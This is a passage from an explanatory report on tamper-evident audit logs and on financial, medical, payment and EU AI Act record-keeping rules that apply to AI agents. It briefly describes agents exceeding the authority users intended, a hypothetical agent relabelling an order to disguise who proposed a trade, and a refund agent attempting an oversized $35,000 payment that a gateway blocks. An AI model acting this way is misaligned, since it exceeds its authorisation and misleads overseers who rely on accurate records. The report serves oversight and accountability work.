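| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low | The log, if others have copied it | Yes, with enough witnesses or comparison |
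| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and nobody can rewrite its history | Medium | The root, but not the records | Yes, if everyone checks the same account |

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time. This would stop the bank from inventing an approval in December and claiming it dated from November. But the authority doesn't compare the hashes it receives, so the bank could get valid timestamps for both versions of its log.

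A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain and anyone can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is the only one of these methods that works when the two sides haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This slightly overstates the case, because the payment company still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the bank. In their design, the bank publishes this elsewhere, for example in a signed notice. If the same account later posts a second root for the same batch, the first one counts and the second is evidence against the bank.

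### How the Flight Recorder performed

The Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain. It seals its records in batches, usually of 100, and computes a Merkle root M(t) for each batch. It then links the batches:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The blockchain stores only the 32-byte R(t) and a link to the previous value. If the bank deletes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches.

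The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two, and added the protections one at a time. The table shows how often each set-up detected the change.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
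| Reordering records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split view | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the ten chosen positions, the hash chain missed a change only in the last record, the known weak spot of a bare chain. In a log of 10,000 records, that would still leave only one record unprotected, so the 90% doesn't mean that a hash chain misses one change in ten.

The Merkle tree revealed changes to the last record because the test used hashes saved when the batch was sealed. An intruder can recompute a tree as easily as a bare chain, so detection requires an earlier root or a copy of the records stored elsewhere. Records in an unsealed batch don't have a root yet.

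The split view result is also weaker evidence for blockchains than it seems. The researchers created a second version of the log and compared its roots with those they had anchored. Any outsider with a copy of the original roots could have made the same comparison without a blockchain. The researchers did not test signed digests, trusted timestamps or any other alternative, and they leave comparing these with blockchains for future work.

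Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per record, while the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The protections therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's summary presents the totals as the added amounts. About one record in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the system had to sign a blockchain transaction. A live system could do most of that work in the background.

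### What a blockchain would cost

To estimate the fees, the researchers sent 100 transactions to Base Sepolia, a test network where the money isn't real. Each used an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work on which Ethereum and related networks base their fees. The researchers then assumed a price for gas and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency. On a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, one transaction would cost:

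91,800 × 0.01 billionths of an ether × $2,500 ≈ $0.0023

At one transaction per 100 records, 100,000 records need 1,000 transactions, which cost $2.30 in total. On Ethereum itself, at an assumed gas price 3,000 times higher, the total is $6,885. The work per transaction was measured, but the dollar amounts are projections that change with both prices.

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 refunds a day with eight records each. Those records would fill 800 batches, which would cost about $1.84 a day to post on the cheaper network or about $5,500 on Ethereum. The fee depends on the number of transactions, not the number of records, so posting one root an hour would reduce the daily cost to about 6 cents on the cheaper network or $165 on Ethereum. But an intruder would then have up to an hour to change new records before they were anchored.

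### Blockchain or independent witnesses?

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties are strangers. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might demand a refund from a bank that has no contract with the shop, and the two companies might share no auditor or log operator. A root on a public blockchain would also remain available if the bank and its witnesses all closed down.

A posted root wouldn't help much if the records were gone. It can prove that a log existed and confirm a copy of a record that someone else kept, but nobody can recover the approval from the root's 32 bytes. The bank could also delay posting a root while it rewrote recent records, so someone would have to watch for late roots. Many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator goes offline, users can go through Ethereum instead, but the delay leaves new records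 unprotected for longer.

Witnesses avoid the fees and respond faster, but outsiders have to agree on which witnesses to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that when the two sides already agree on an auditor, a transparency log or trusted timestamps may be cheaper and simpler. Neither Bindschaedler's group nor Valsorda is entirely neutral, since two of the group's three researchers work at an institute for cryptoeconomics and Valsorda helped develop the witness system.

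Witnesses look like the better choice for the refund. The bank already has a regulator, an external auditor and a contract with its payment company, and all three could sign its roots. They have different interests, so they are unlikely to help the bank keep two versions of the log. To guard against collusion among them as well, the bank could post one root a day to a public blockchain. Under the researchers' assumptions, that would cost less than a cent a day on the cheaper network and about $7 on Ethereum.

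## What do record-keeping rules in finance, medicine and payments require?

The main record-keeping rules for trading, medicines, health data and card payments don't mention witnesses, Merkle trees or hash chains, so a bank that has three outside witnesses sign its refund log does more than most regulators require. The rules differ in who is expected to act, what the record must contain and how firms must protect it.

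Few of these rules cover a $35 refund into an ordinary bank account, because it isn't a securities trade or a health record, and the card rules matter only if the money goes back to a payment card. But a bank designing its own audit trail can learn from all of them, especially the trading rules, which have required people and algorithms to be included in the same record since 2018.

### A person or an algorithm

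An investment firm that buys or sells shares in the EU has to report the trade to its regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out what goes into the report. One field identifies who or what decided to buy or sell the instrument, and another identifies who or what was responsible for the execution, such as choosing the market or the firm to send the order to. Either field can hold a person's identifier or an algorithm's code. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its May 2024 version still had both fields.

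The regulation's stated reason is market abuse. A supervisor that suspects someone of manipulating a share price can search for every trade that the same person or algorithm decided on, even if the trades were for different clients.

The identifying code for an algorithm must be unique to the set of software code or the trading strategy that makes it up, whatever the algorithm trades. The firm must use the identifying code consistently for that algorithm or version, and the identifying code must be unique over time. An investigator who finds one in an old report therefore doesn't have to check whether the firm later reused it. The firm also needs a register of what each identifying code stood for, because the identifying code alone doesn't describe the algorithm.

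Transaction reports cover only completed trades. *Identification of the relevant parties*, an article in a companion regulation, requires trading venues such as stock exchanges to keep the same two identities for every order, including orders that never led to a trade.

### An order decided by a trader and executed by an algorithm

Suppose Ann Byrne, an Irish trader born on 14 March 1985, decides that an investment firm should buy 20,000 shares with its own money. Byrne hands the job to an algorithm with the code EXEC-0042, which picks the venue and the moment. The main entries would look like this:

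| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Investment decision within firm | IE19850314ANN##BYRNE |
| Execution within firm | EXEC-0042 |
| Trading capacity | DEAL (the firm is trading for itself) |
| Firm's code for the order | F-7731 |
| Venue's code for the order | V-90215 |

Byrne's identifier combines a country code, a date of birth and the first five letters of each name. Names shorter than five letters are padded with #. For some nationalities, the firm uses a national number instead.

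The two order codes connect the firm's records to the venue's. *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to record both codes. The firm's own code only has to be unique within one trading day and one instrument, so an investigator searching for F-7731 also needs the date and the name of the share.

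The venue then records each thing that happens to the order. With the codes from the FCA's format for venues, the afternoon might go as follows:

| Sequence number | Time (UTC) | Code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50112 | 14:00:04.218310 | NEWO | The venue received the order |
| 50127 | 14:00:09.771045 | PARF | The firm bought 8,000 of the 20,000 shares |
| 50260 | 14:01:30.004912 | REME | The firm raised its limit price |
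| 50301 | 14:02:12.660108 | REMH | The venue's staff reduced the order after the firm reported a computer fault |
| 50344 | 14:02:15.093377 | FILL | The firm bought the remaining shares |

The sequence numbers jump because the venue also numbers events for other orders. An auditor looking for missing events has to check the venue's whole sequence, not just the five entries for this order.

The code REMH means that a member of the venue's staff changed the order. If the venue's software had changed it automatically, the code would have been REMA. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, needed a similar distinction, because support staff inserted some transactions that looked like the branch's own. The venue's codes are less precise about changes made by the firm. REME shows that the change came from the firm, but not whether Byrne or the algorithm raised the price.

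Timestamps are useful only if the clocks agree. The EU's original clock rules, from 2017, allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to be off by at most 100 microseconds.

### How firms have to protect trading records

A separate 2017 EU regulation on how investment firms operate requires them to keep records from which a regulator can reconstruct each key stage of a transaction. Firms may correct a record, but the correction and the earlier contents must both be easy to find, and it must be impossible to alter the record in any other way. Firms can choose the technology, and could use write-once storage, a database that keeps every version, or a hash chain with a safely stored copy of its latest hash.

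The transaction reporting rules also deal with missing records. Firms must be able to identify errors, omissions and duplicates in their reports, and to authenticate the source of each report. They must also regularly compare their own trading records with samples of the data the regulator received. A bank could reconcile its payment system with its audit trail in the same way, but here a supervisor holds the second record, so an insider at the firm would find it much harder to alter both.

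### What the two fields miss when agents trade

Each field has room for one name. If Byrne set the limit price and the algorithm chose the venue, the firm has to decide which was "primarily responsible" for the execution, and the report omits the other. The firm must use criteria it fixed in advance, which prevents it from choosing whichever is more convenient to blame after something goes wrong.

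The report would leave out more participants if AI agents handled the trade. Suppose a research agent reads the news and suggests a share, a portfolio agent decides how many to buy, and an execution agent picks the venue. The report would name the portfolio and execution agents but not the research agent, even if a false news story had misled that agent and caused the purchase. Nor would it name the employee who allowed the portfolio agent to spend up to a certain amount. The regulation has fields for someone who makes decisions on a client's behalf, so it can represent one step of delegation, while the nested "act" claims in a token can represent any number.

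The regulation also doesn't explain how to report an investment decision shared by a person and an algorithm. It does cover investment decisions shared by several people, and execution shared by a person and an algorithm. If an agent recommends a trade and Byrne accepts it two seconds later, the firm would probably report Byrne, and a supervisor searching for trades prompted by the agent would not find this one.

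The rules on codes don't fit changing models well either. Suppose the firm rents its agent's model and the provider updates it, while the firm's own software and strategy stay the same. One could argue that the agent needs a new code because the model is part of the "set of code", or that the old code still applies because the strategy is unchanged. The second reading is convenient for firms but would put trades from before and after the update under one code, although the agent may now behave differently. A firm should either assign a new code for each model version or record the dates of the versions in its register. Both options depend on the provider announcing its updates.

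Firms also don't have to give each running copy of an algorithm its own identifying code, so a report may not show which copy of an agent made a decision.

Finally, the fields cover only decisions inside the firm. The regulation tells firms to fill in the first field only when they decide for themselves or have a client's permission to decide on the client's behalf. If a customer's personal AI agent sends an order to a broker, the broker leaves that field blank, just as it would if the customer had typed the order, so the regulator can't tell whether the customer or the agent sent it.

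These are reasons to extend the model rather than discard it. A firm could treat the two fields as a summary and link them to a fuller record with the complete chain, the model version and the approvals. For its refunds, the bank could record who decided on the refund in one field and who carried out the payment in the other, with a link to the fuller record.

### Recent reforms

Regulators have been revising the requirements for these reports, mainly to make reporting cheaper and more consistent. In November 2025 the FCA proposed reducing the number of fields in UK transaction reports from 65 to 52. The EU amended the law behind its own reports in 2024 and asked its markets authority, ESMA, to work out how firms should link related transactions. ESMA paused its changes to the reporting rules in 2025 while it looked for ways to simplify them.

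Links between transactions would help an investigator follow an order through several firms, but they would not show who had authorised whom, because an agent can delegate work to another agent without a transaction.

### Write-once storage or an audit trail: SEC Rule 17a-4

In the US, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers, how long to keep their records and in what form. For many years, a firm that kept them electronically had to use write-once storage. In October 2022 the SEC added a second option, and firms can now choose:

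- They can store records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase until the retention period ends.
- They can store records in an ordinary system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail has to include every change and deletion, its date and time and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. It must also contain whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

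The second option suits systems whose records change often, because a firm doesn't need to copy each new version to separate storage. It makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. The rule doesn't require a hash chain, so the trail may be no harder to forge than any other database entry. A firm that chooses this option should protect the trail from its own administrators.

The rule's text doesn't make clear who the "individual" is when an agent changes a record. Suppose an agent at a brokerage changes an order from "solicited" to "unsolicited", which makes it look as if the customer, not the broker, had thought of the trade. The firm could argue that no individual made the change, so the requirement isn't applicable and it can leave the name out. Under a stricter reading, the firm would have to name the employee who set the agent to work.

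An investigator would need the names of both the agent and the employee. The rule requires any other information that shows a record is authentic and reliable, which is a good argument for recording both names. Nothing in the rule prevents a firm from doing so.

The write-once storage option doesn't require a firm to record who made a change. The firm would save the altered order as a new record next to the old one. An examiner could be certain that both versions were genuine and still not know who or what made the second one.

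The SEC's rule on which records to create, 17a-3, was also written with people in mind. The record of a customer's order must identify any person who entered or accepted it for the customer. If the customer entered the order electronically, the record can note that instead. An employee's AI agent that enters an order is not the customer, and it is not clearly a person under the rule.

### Are prompts records?

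If an employee asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a client, the firm has to keep the letter as a business communication. As of July 2026, US regulators had not decided whether the firm must also keep the employee's instructions to the chatbot, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer who has ChatGPT draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. The officer's firm then faces allegations that it failed to keep records and supervise the officer.

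A panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers reached a similar view in the same month. They found no retention rules specific to AI, but held that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Red Oak, the technology firm that organised the panel, sells to firms that worry about compliance, but the panel's conclusion agrees with what regulators have published.

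For agents, the safer course is to treat a prompt as a record when it leads to a trade, a payment or a message to a customer. The prompt is then an instruction, not just a draft, and someone would need to read it to find out whether the agent did what the employee wanted.

### FINRA's statements on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

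FINRA's *GenAI* chapter warns that AI agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that long chains of reasoning can make results hard to trace. It invites firms to consider how they will track agents' actions and decisions, monitor what agents can access, and decide where a person should step in. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. Tracking model versions would fill one of the gaps in the European trading reports.

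All of these are suggestions. FINRA intends its rules to be neutral about technology, so a firm that uses an agent has the same duties as one that doesn't. A later blog post by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists the kinds of agents firms are exploring, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. Ruppert adds that the post creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

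InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* counts strong logging and audit capabilities among the emerging "baseline expectations". FINRA's blog post doesn't quite support this, because it lists poor auditability as a risk but doesn't tell firms to log anything. A firm would still be unwise to go without logs, because an examiner who asks how it supervised an agent will want evidence.

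### The FCA's paper of October 2026

The UK has taken a similar approach. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

The paper found that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving their uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. It also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). An inventory can't replace an audit trail, because it lists which agents exist and not what they did. But without an inventory, someone who finds a name such as refund-agent-17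 in a log may be unable to identify the agent.

The paper treats it as good practice for firms to find out about significant changes to a supplier's model. It also warns them against relying too heavily on human review, which can become box-ticking. A record that employee 3140 approved a refund therefore may not satisfy a supervisor unless the bank can also show that the employee had the time and information to question the refund.

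In a speech on the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, announced that firms' incident reporting would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that the regulator is planning a framework for agents in finance that would cover their identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability. The two trading fields handle these subjects badly. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) found no detail yet on the framework's contents.

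To report near-misses, firms would need to log refused attempts as well as completed transactions, because a near-miss often results in no payment or trade. If the refund agent had tried to send $35,000 and the gateway had blocked it, a bank that recorded only completed payments would have no record of the attempt to report.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November. Part of it covers customers who send their own agents to a firm. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A firm that follows this advice would have the information missing from the blank field in a trading report.

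Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people made and carried out, so for now a record that names a person usually identifies the decision-maker correctly, though it may leave out what that person relied on. The firms that answered don't represent the whole sector.

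### Medicines: Part 11, Annex 11 and Annex 22

In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 covers the electronic records that medicine makers and researchers keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The regulation, whose core dates from 1997, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information, and organizations must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

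Suppose an AI agent in a drug factory corrects a drying temperature in a batch record from 48 °C to 43 °C. Part 11 doesn't define "operator", so the company could dispute whether the agent is one. That would be a weak argument to an inspector, who wants to know whether the drug reached the right temperature and who decided that 48 °C was a mistake. The audit trail should keep both temperatures, the agent's name and the reason for the change.

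The FDA has not always enforced this clause strictly. In 2003 guidance, it said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit trail requirements, but still expected companies to follow the other rules on keeping reliable records.

Part 11 is much clearer about signatures. An electronic signature belongs to one person, and only that person may use it. The company must verify the person's identity, and the signed record must show their name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An agent can therefore prepare a batch record for someone to sign, but a company breaks the rule if it gives the agent an employee's signing password.

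The EU's equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether a system needs an audit trail, document the reason for any change or deletion, and review the trail regularly. Systems should also record the identity of "operators" who enter, change, confirm or delete data. Only a Qualified Person, a specialist with legal responsibility for the product, can certify a batch for release.

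In July 2025 the European Commission published a stricter draft, which would make audit trails the norm for systems in which users can change data. The trail would show who changed what, when and why, and users could not edit it. However, the draft's logging requirement refers to "manual" interactions, which seems to leave out changes that an agent makes by itself. A manufacturer could therefore follow the wording and still record little of what its software does.

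A draft of Annex 22, on AI, came out at the same time. It would allow models in critical manufacturing tasks only if they don't keep learning during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would rule out generative AI and large language models for those tasks, but let them help with less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for the results. The draft would therefore keep most AI agents out of the decisions for which an audit trail matters most.

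The consultation on both drafts closed in October 2025. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a revised one takes effect, so a manufacturer has to check which text is in force before designing a system.

### Health records: HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, requires US hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique name or number for tracking.

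The rule doesn't list what a log entry must contain, so it doesn't expressly require the patient, the purpose or the person behind a request to be recorded. It does require organisations to examine their activity records regularly. This would have helped Anthropic, which had unread evidence of break-ins in its transcripts.

HIPAA defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access. This is broader than the SEC's "individual", but it is unclear whether software counts as an entity. Either way, a hospital that investigates staff for looking up their neighbours' records needs to know whether a nurse or the nurse's agent opened a file. It should therefore give the agent its own identifier and record the nurse as the principal.

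In January 2025 the US health department proposed a tougher version of the rule, which would require unique identifiers for "technology assets" as well as users. That would come closer to requiring that software be identified, but a hospital would still need to record whom the software was acting for.

The Security Rule requires organisations to guard health information against improper alteration or destruction, but leaves the methods to them. It has no matching requirement specifically for logs. The rule sets a six-year retention period for the documentation it requires, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes ordinary system logs.

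### Card payments: PCI DSS

If the bank returned the $35 to a customer's credit card and the agent handled the card number, the bank would have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The card companies impose this standard through contracts; it isn't a law. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, has the most specific logging rules of all these texts.

Each log entry must contain the user's identity, the type of event, the date and time, whether it succeeded, where it came from, and which data or system it affected. The bank must log:

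- individual users' access to cardholder data
- everything that administrators do
- failed attempts to get access
- access to the logs themselves
- any starting, stopping or pausing of the logs

The last item reveals some gaps that a sequence number would miss, such as an hour when an administrator had turned logging off.

The standard also explicitly requires tamper evidence. The bank must run software that raises an alert if anyone changes existing log data, and it must promptly copy its logs to a central server or another place where they are hard to modify. It must keep the logs for at least a year, with the latest three months available immediately. The bank can choose its own tools, so it could use a hash chain to detect changes, provided that software checks the chain and sends the alert.

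PCI DSS requires every person to have a unique ID. Software instead runs under system or application accounts, which may have only the permissions they need, and the bank must review those permissions periodically. A person may log in to such an account only in exceptional cases, with a documented reason and management's approval, and the bank must still be able to attribute each action to that person.

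This prevents employees from using service accounts to conceal their identity. Agents tend to cause the opposite problem, in which the software's actions are logged under an employee's name. The standard allows shared IDs only as an exception, so an assessor could reasonably object to an agent that uses employee 2208's login. But if the agent uses a system account, the required fields identify only that account, so a log could meet every requirement without recording that employee 2208 had asked for the refund.

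### How the rules compare

The table leaves out the FINRA and FCA statements on agents because they create no requirements. In the second column, "yes" means that a rule expects changes to a record to be detectable. The evidence of a change might still not survive a dishonest administrator.

| Rule | Does it demand tamper evidence? | Does it leave the method open? | Does it assume a human actor? |
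|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK trading rules | Yes, corrections and earlier contents must be visible | Yes | No, a person or an algorithm can fill either field |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes with the audit trail option; write-once storage prevents changes instead | Partly, firms choose between two options | Mostly, it asks for the "individual", but only "if applicable" |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, changes must not obscure earlier entries | Yes | Mostly for entries, entirely for signatures |
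| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment | Yes | Mostly, it refers to "operators" |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Not specifically for logs | Yes | Unclear, a user is a "person or entity" |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Yes, changes to existing logs must trigger an alert | Partly, the bank chooses the tools | No, but it has separate rules for people and system accounts |

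## What logging does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in almost every industry, but its logging duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. A bank's agent that refunds a $35 fee probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the bank also had it judge whether a customer is creditworthy enough for an overdraft.

### When is an agent high-risk?

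Most high-risk systems fall under Annex III, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises as a list of uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act also treats AI in products such as medical devices as high-risk if the AI affects safety and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The Act's logging requirements depend on a system's use, not on whether it is an agent. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples such as agents that score credit applications, filter CVs or triage emergency calls. The Act originally didn't mention agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended it in July, names "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

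A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. An agent that only sorts loan applications into folders might qualify. Help Net Security considers the exception hard to justify for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and a credit agent almost always does. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

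The European Union's amendment narrowed the high-risk class for products. AI used only for convenience, automation or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that books appointments for a hospital scanner would probably not be high-risk, but one that sets the radiation dose would be.

The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, and on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a credit agent on a rented model is usually both. The bank must agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. It could use this agreement to require notice of model updates, so that its logs show the right model version.

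### Who has to do what?

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain in the instructions how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

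The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". This describes what the system must be able to do. A deployer that switched the recording off could argue that Article 12 binds only the provider, but would then struggle to explain how it was monitoring the system.

Help Net Security points out that handwritten notes don't count as automatic recording, and that "lifetime" covers every release until the system retires. The logs don't have to be kept that long. Six months is the minimum, but the right period depends on the system's purpose and on other laws, including data protection law. If an employer's recruitment agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant complained in September, an employer that kept logs for only six months would have no logs of the decision. Banks have to keep these logs with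 the records that financial services law already requires.

If an outside company hosts the agent, that company may hold the records of tool calls while the employer holds the records of final decisions. Each has to keep its own logs, but Articles 19 and 26 don't require shared identifiers, so an investigator may be unable to match the two sets of records.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, although Help Net Security states that the higher limit applies to companies of every size. The European Union's amendment extended the lower limit to slightly larger companies.

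### Purposes instead of fields

Article 12 doesn't list what an ordinary log entry must contain. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping deployers monitor how it operates

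Suppose a credit agent logs the time, the model version, the applicant's data and the score for each application. The provider could use this log to discover that an update had made the agent reject far more people from one district. The log might therefore serve its purposes without naming the employee who requested the assessment or the manager who overrode the result.

The purposes sometimes require records of people's actions too. If managers reverse half of the agent's rejections, the bank needs to know that to monitor the agent properly. But the provider decides which events are relevant, and it could record the number of reversals without recording who made them. An auditor checking whether one manager was approving loans for friends would need to know who made each reversal.

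### Does a log that someone can alter comply?

Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper evidence. Help Net Security's article argues that this is a gap, because a log that its keeper can change without detection proves nothing to a regulator who asks for it months later. Sahu similarly calls such a record "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". If the bank's staff deleted a month of wrongful rejections from the credit agent's log, nobody could use the log to identify the risk, which is one of the purposes the law gives for keeping it.

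The Act sets the purposes of logging and leaves the method to the provider. Write-once storage or separate administrators might protect a log well enough, and a provider required to use one particular hash chain couldn't switch when a better method appeared. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs or dishonest insiders.

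The reply is more convincing as a reading of the law, since the legislators could have required tamper evidence and did not. An alterable log also has some value, because a provider that wants to know whether its own agent is getting worse has little reason to falsify the data. The provider does have a reason after someone has been harmed, and a regulator could fairly doubt that a log anyone can edit is fit for identifying risks. No court has had to decide the point, because the duties don't apply yet.

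Both critics have a commercial interest. The Help Net Security article's author is building a signing tool, and commercial software already uses Sahu's format. The article also overstates its case when it claims that any system with an outside signing key and a verifiable chain of receipts will satisfy the intent of Article 12. A perfectly signed log that recorded only when the agent started and stopped would serve none of the three purposes properly.

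### Stricter rules for remote biometric identification

Article 12 does set minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The left-hand column follows the list in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example in which a police force searches recorded station footage for a missing child.

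| The log must be able to show | Example |
|---|---|
| When each use started and ended | 6 March 2028, 09:00 to 17:00 |
| Which database the system checked | Missing children, version 212 |
| Which input data led to a match | Image from camera 4 at 11:42 |
| Who verified the result | Officers 51 and 87 |

The example has two officers because Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration and border control.

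This is the only place where Article 12 expressly puts human and machine actions in the same log. A similar rule for the refund would require the bank to record employee 3140's identity with the payment the agent prepared. The Act doesn't require this, even for a high-risk credit agent.

The list still doesn't require the log to show when each officer looked at the match, what was on the screen, whether they disagreed or who ordered the search. It covers only input data that led to a match, so an investigator can't use those entries to find out whether the system missed the child on another camera. Keeping every face would make that check possible but would also mean storing images of everyone who walked through the station.

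The period of use may also be imprecise. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A day-long search could therefore count as one use with hundreds of matches, and the start and end times wouldn't show when each match occurred.

A banking app that customers unlock with their faces isn't covered, because it only confirms that they are who they claim to be.

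### When do the duties apply?

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 unchanged.

| System | New date |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
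| AI embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Older guides, including Help Net Security's, still give August 2026.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendment, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market, so a manufacturer can keep selling identical units after the relevant date. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

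A bank that started using a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties for years. It isn't clear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant design change. If the new model weighed applicants' finances differently, the bank would find it hard to argue that the design was the same. Even while exempt, the bank has a reason to keep a dated record of its model versions, because it would need one to show whether the exemption still applied.

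The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people as well as the Act does, and it can then limit the logging requirements in Articles 12 and 19 for the products those laws cover. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

### The two draft standards

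Following a technical standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two standards are meant to help with Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

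ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European standards body CEN sent prEN 18229-1 out for comment on 28 May and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. Providers of standalone systems would then have about six months before their duties begin, or less if the standard is late.

ISO/IEC 24970 gives people a larger role in logging than Article 12 does. Its November 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows log entries to come from users and outside observers as well as from AI systems. Its examples include a user overriding a result and one AI system handing a decision to another. According to VDE's summary, logs must record details of errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

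The draft is weaker on links between entries. It requires them only where they are technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. A bank that considered a wrong overdraft decision low-risk might not link the agent's recommendation to the employee's approval.

The draft also leaves tamper evidence largely to the organisation, which must identify what integrity protection its logs need. Checking the logs for tampering is one of several steps that logging "can include". A provider could therefore follow the draft without using a hash chain.

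The draft standard prEN 18229-1 defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for the provider or an authority to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These are the checks a product inspector would make, but a bank's auditor also wants to know who asked for an action and who approved it.

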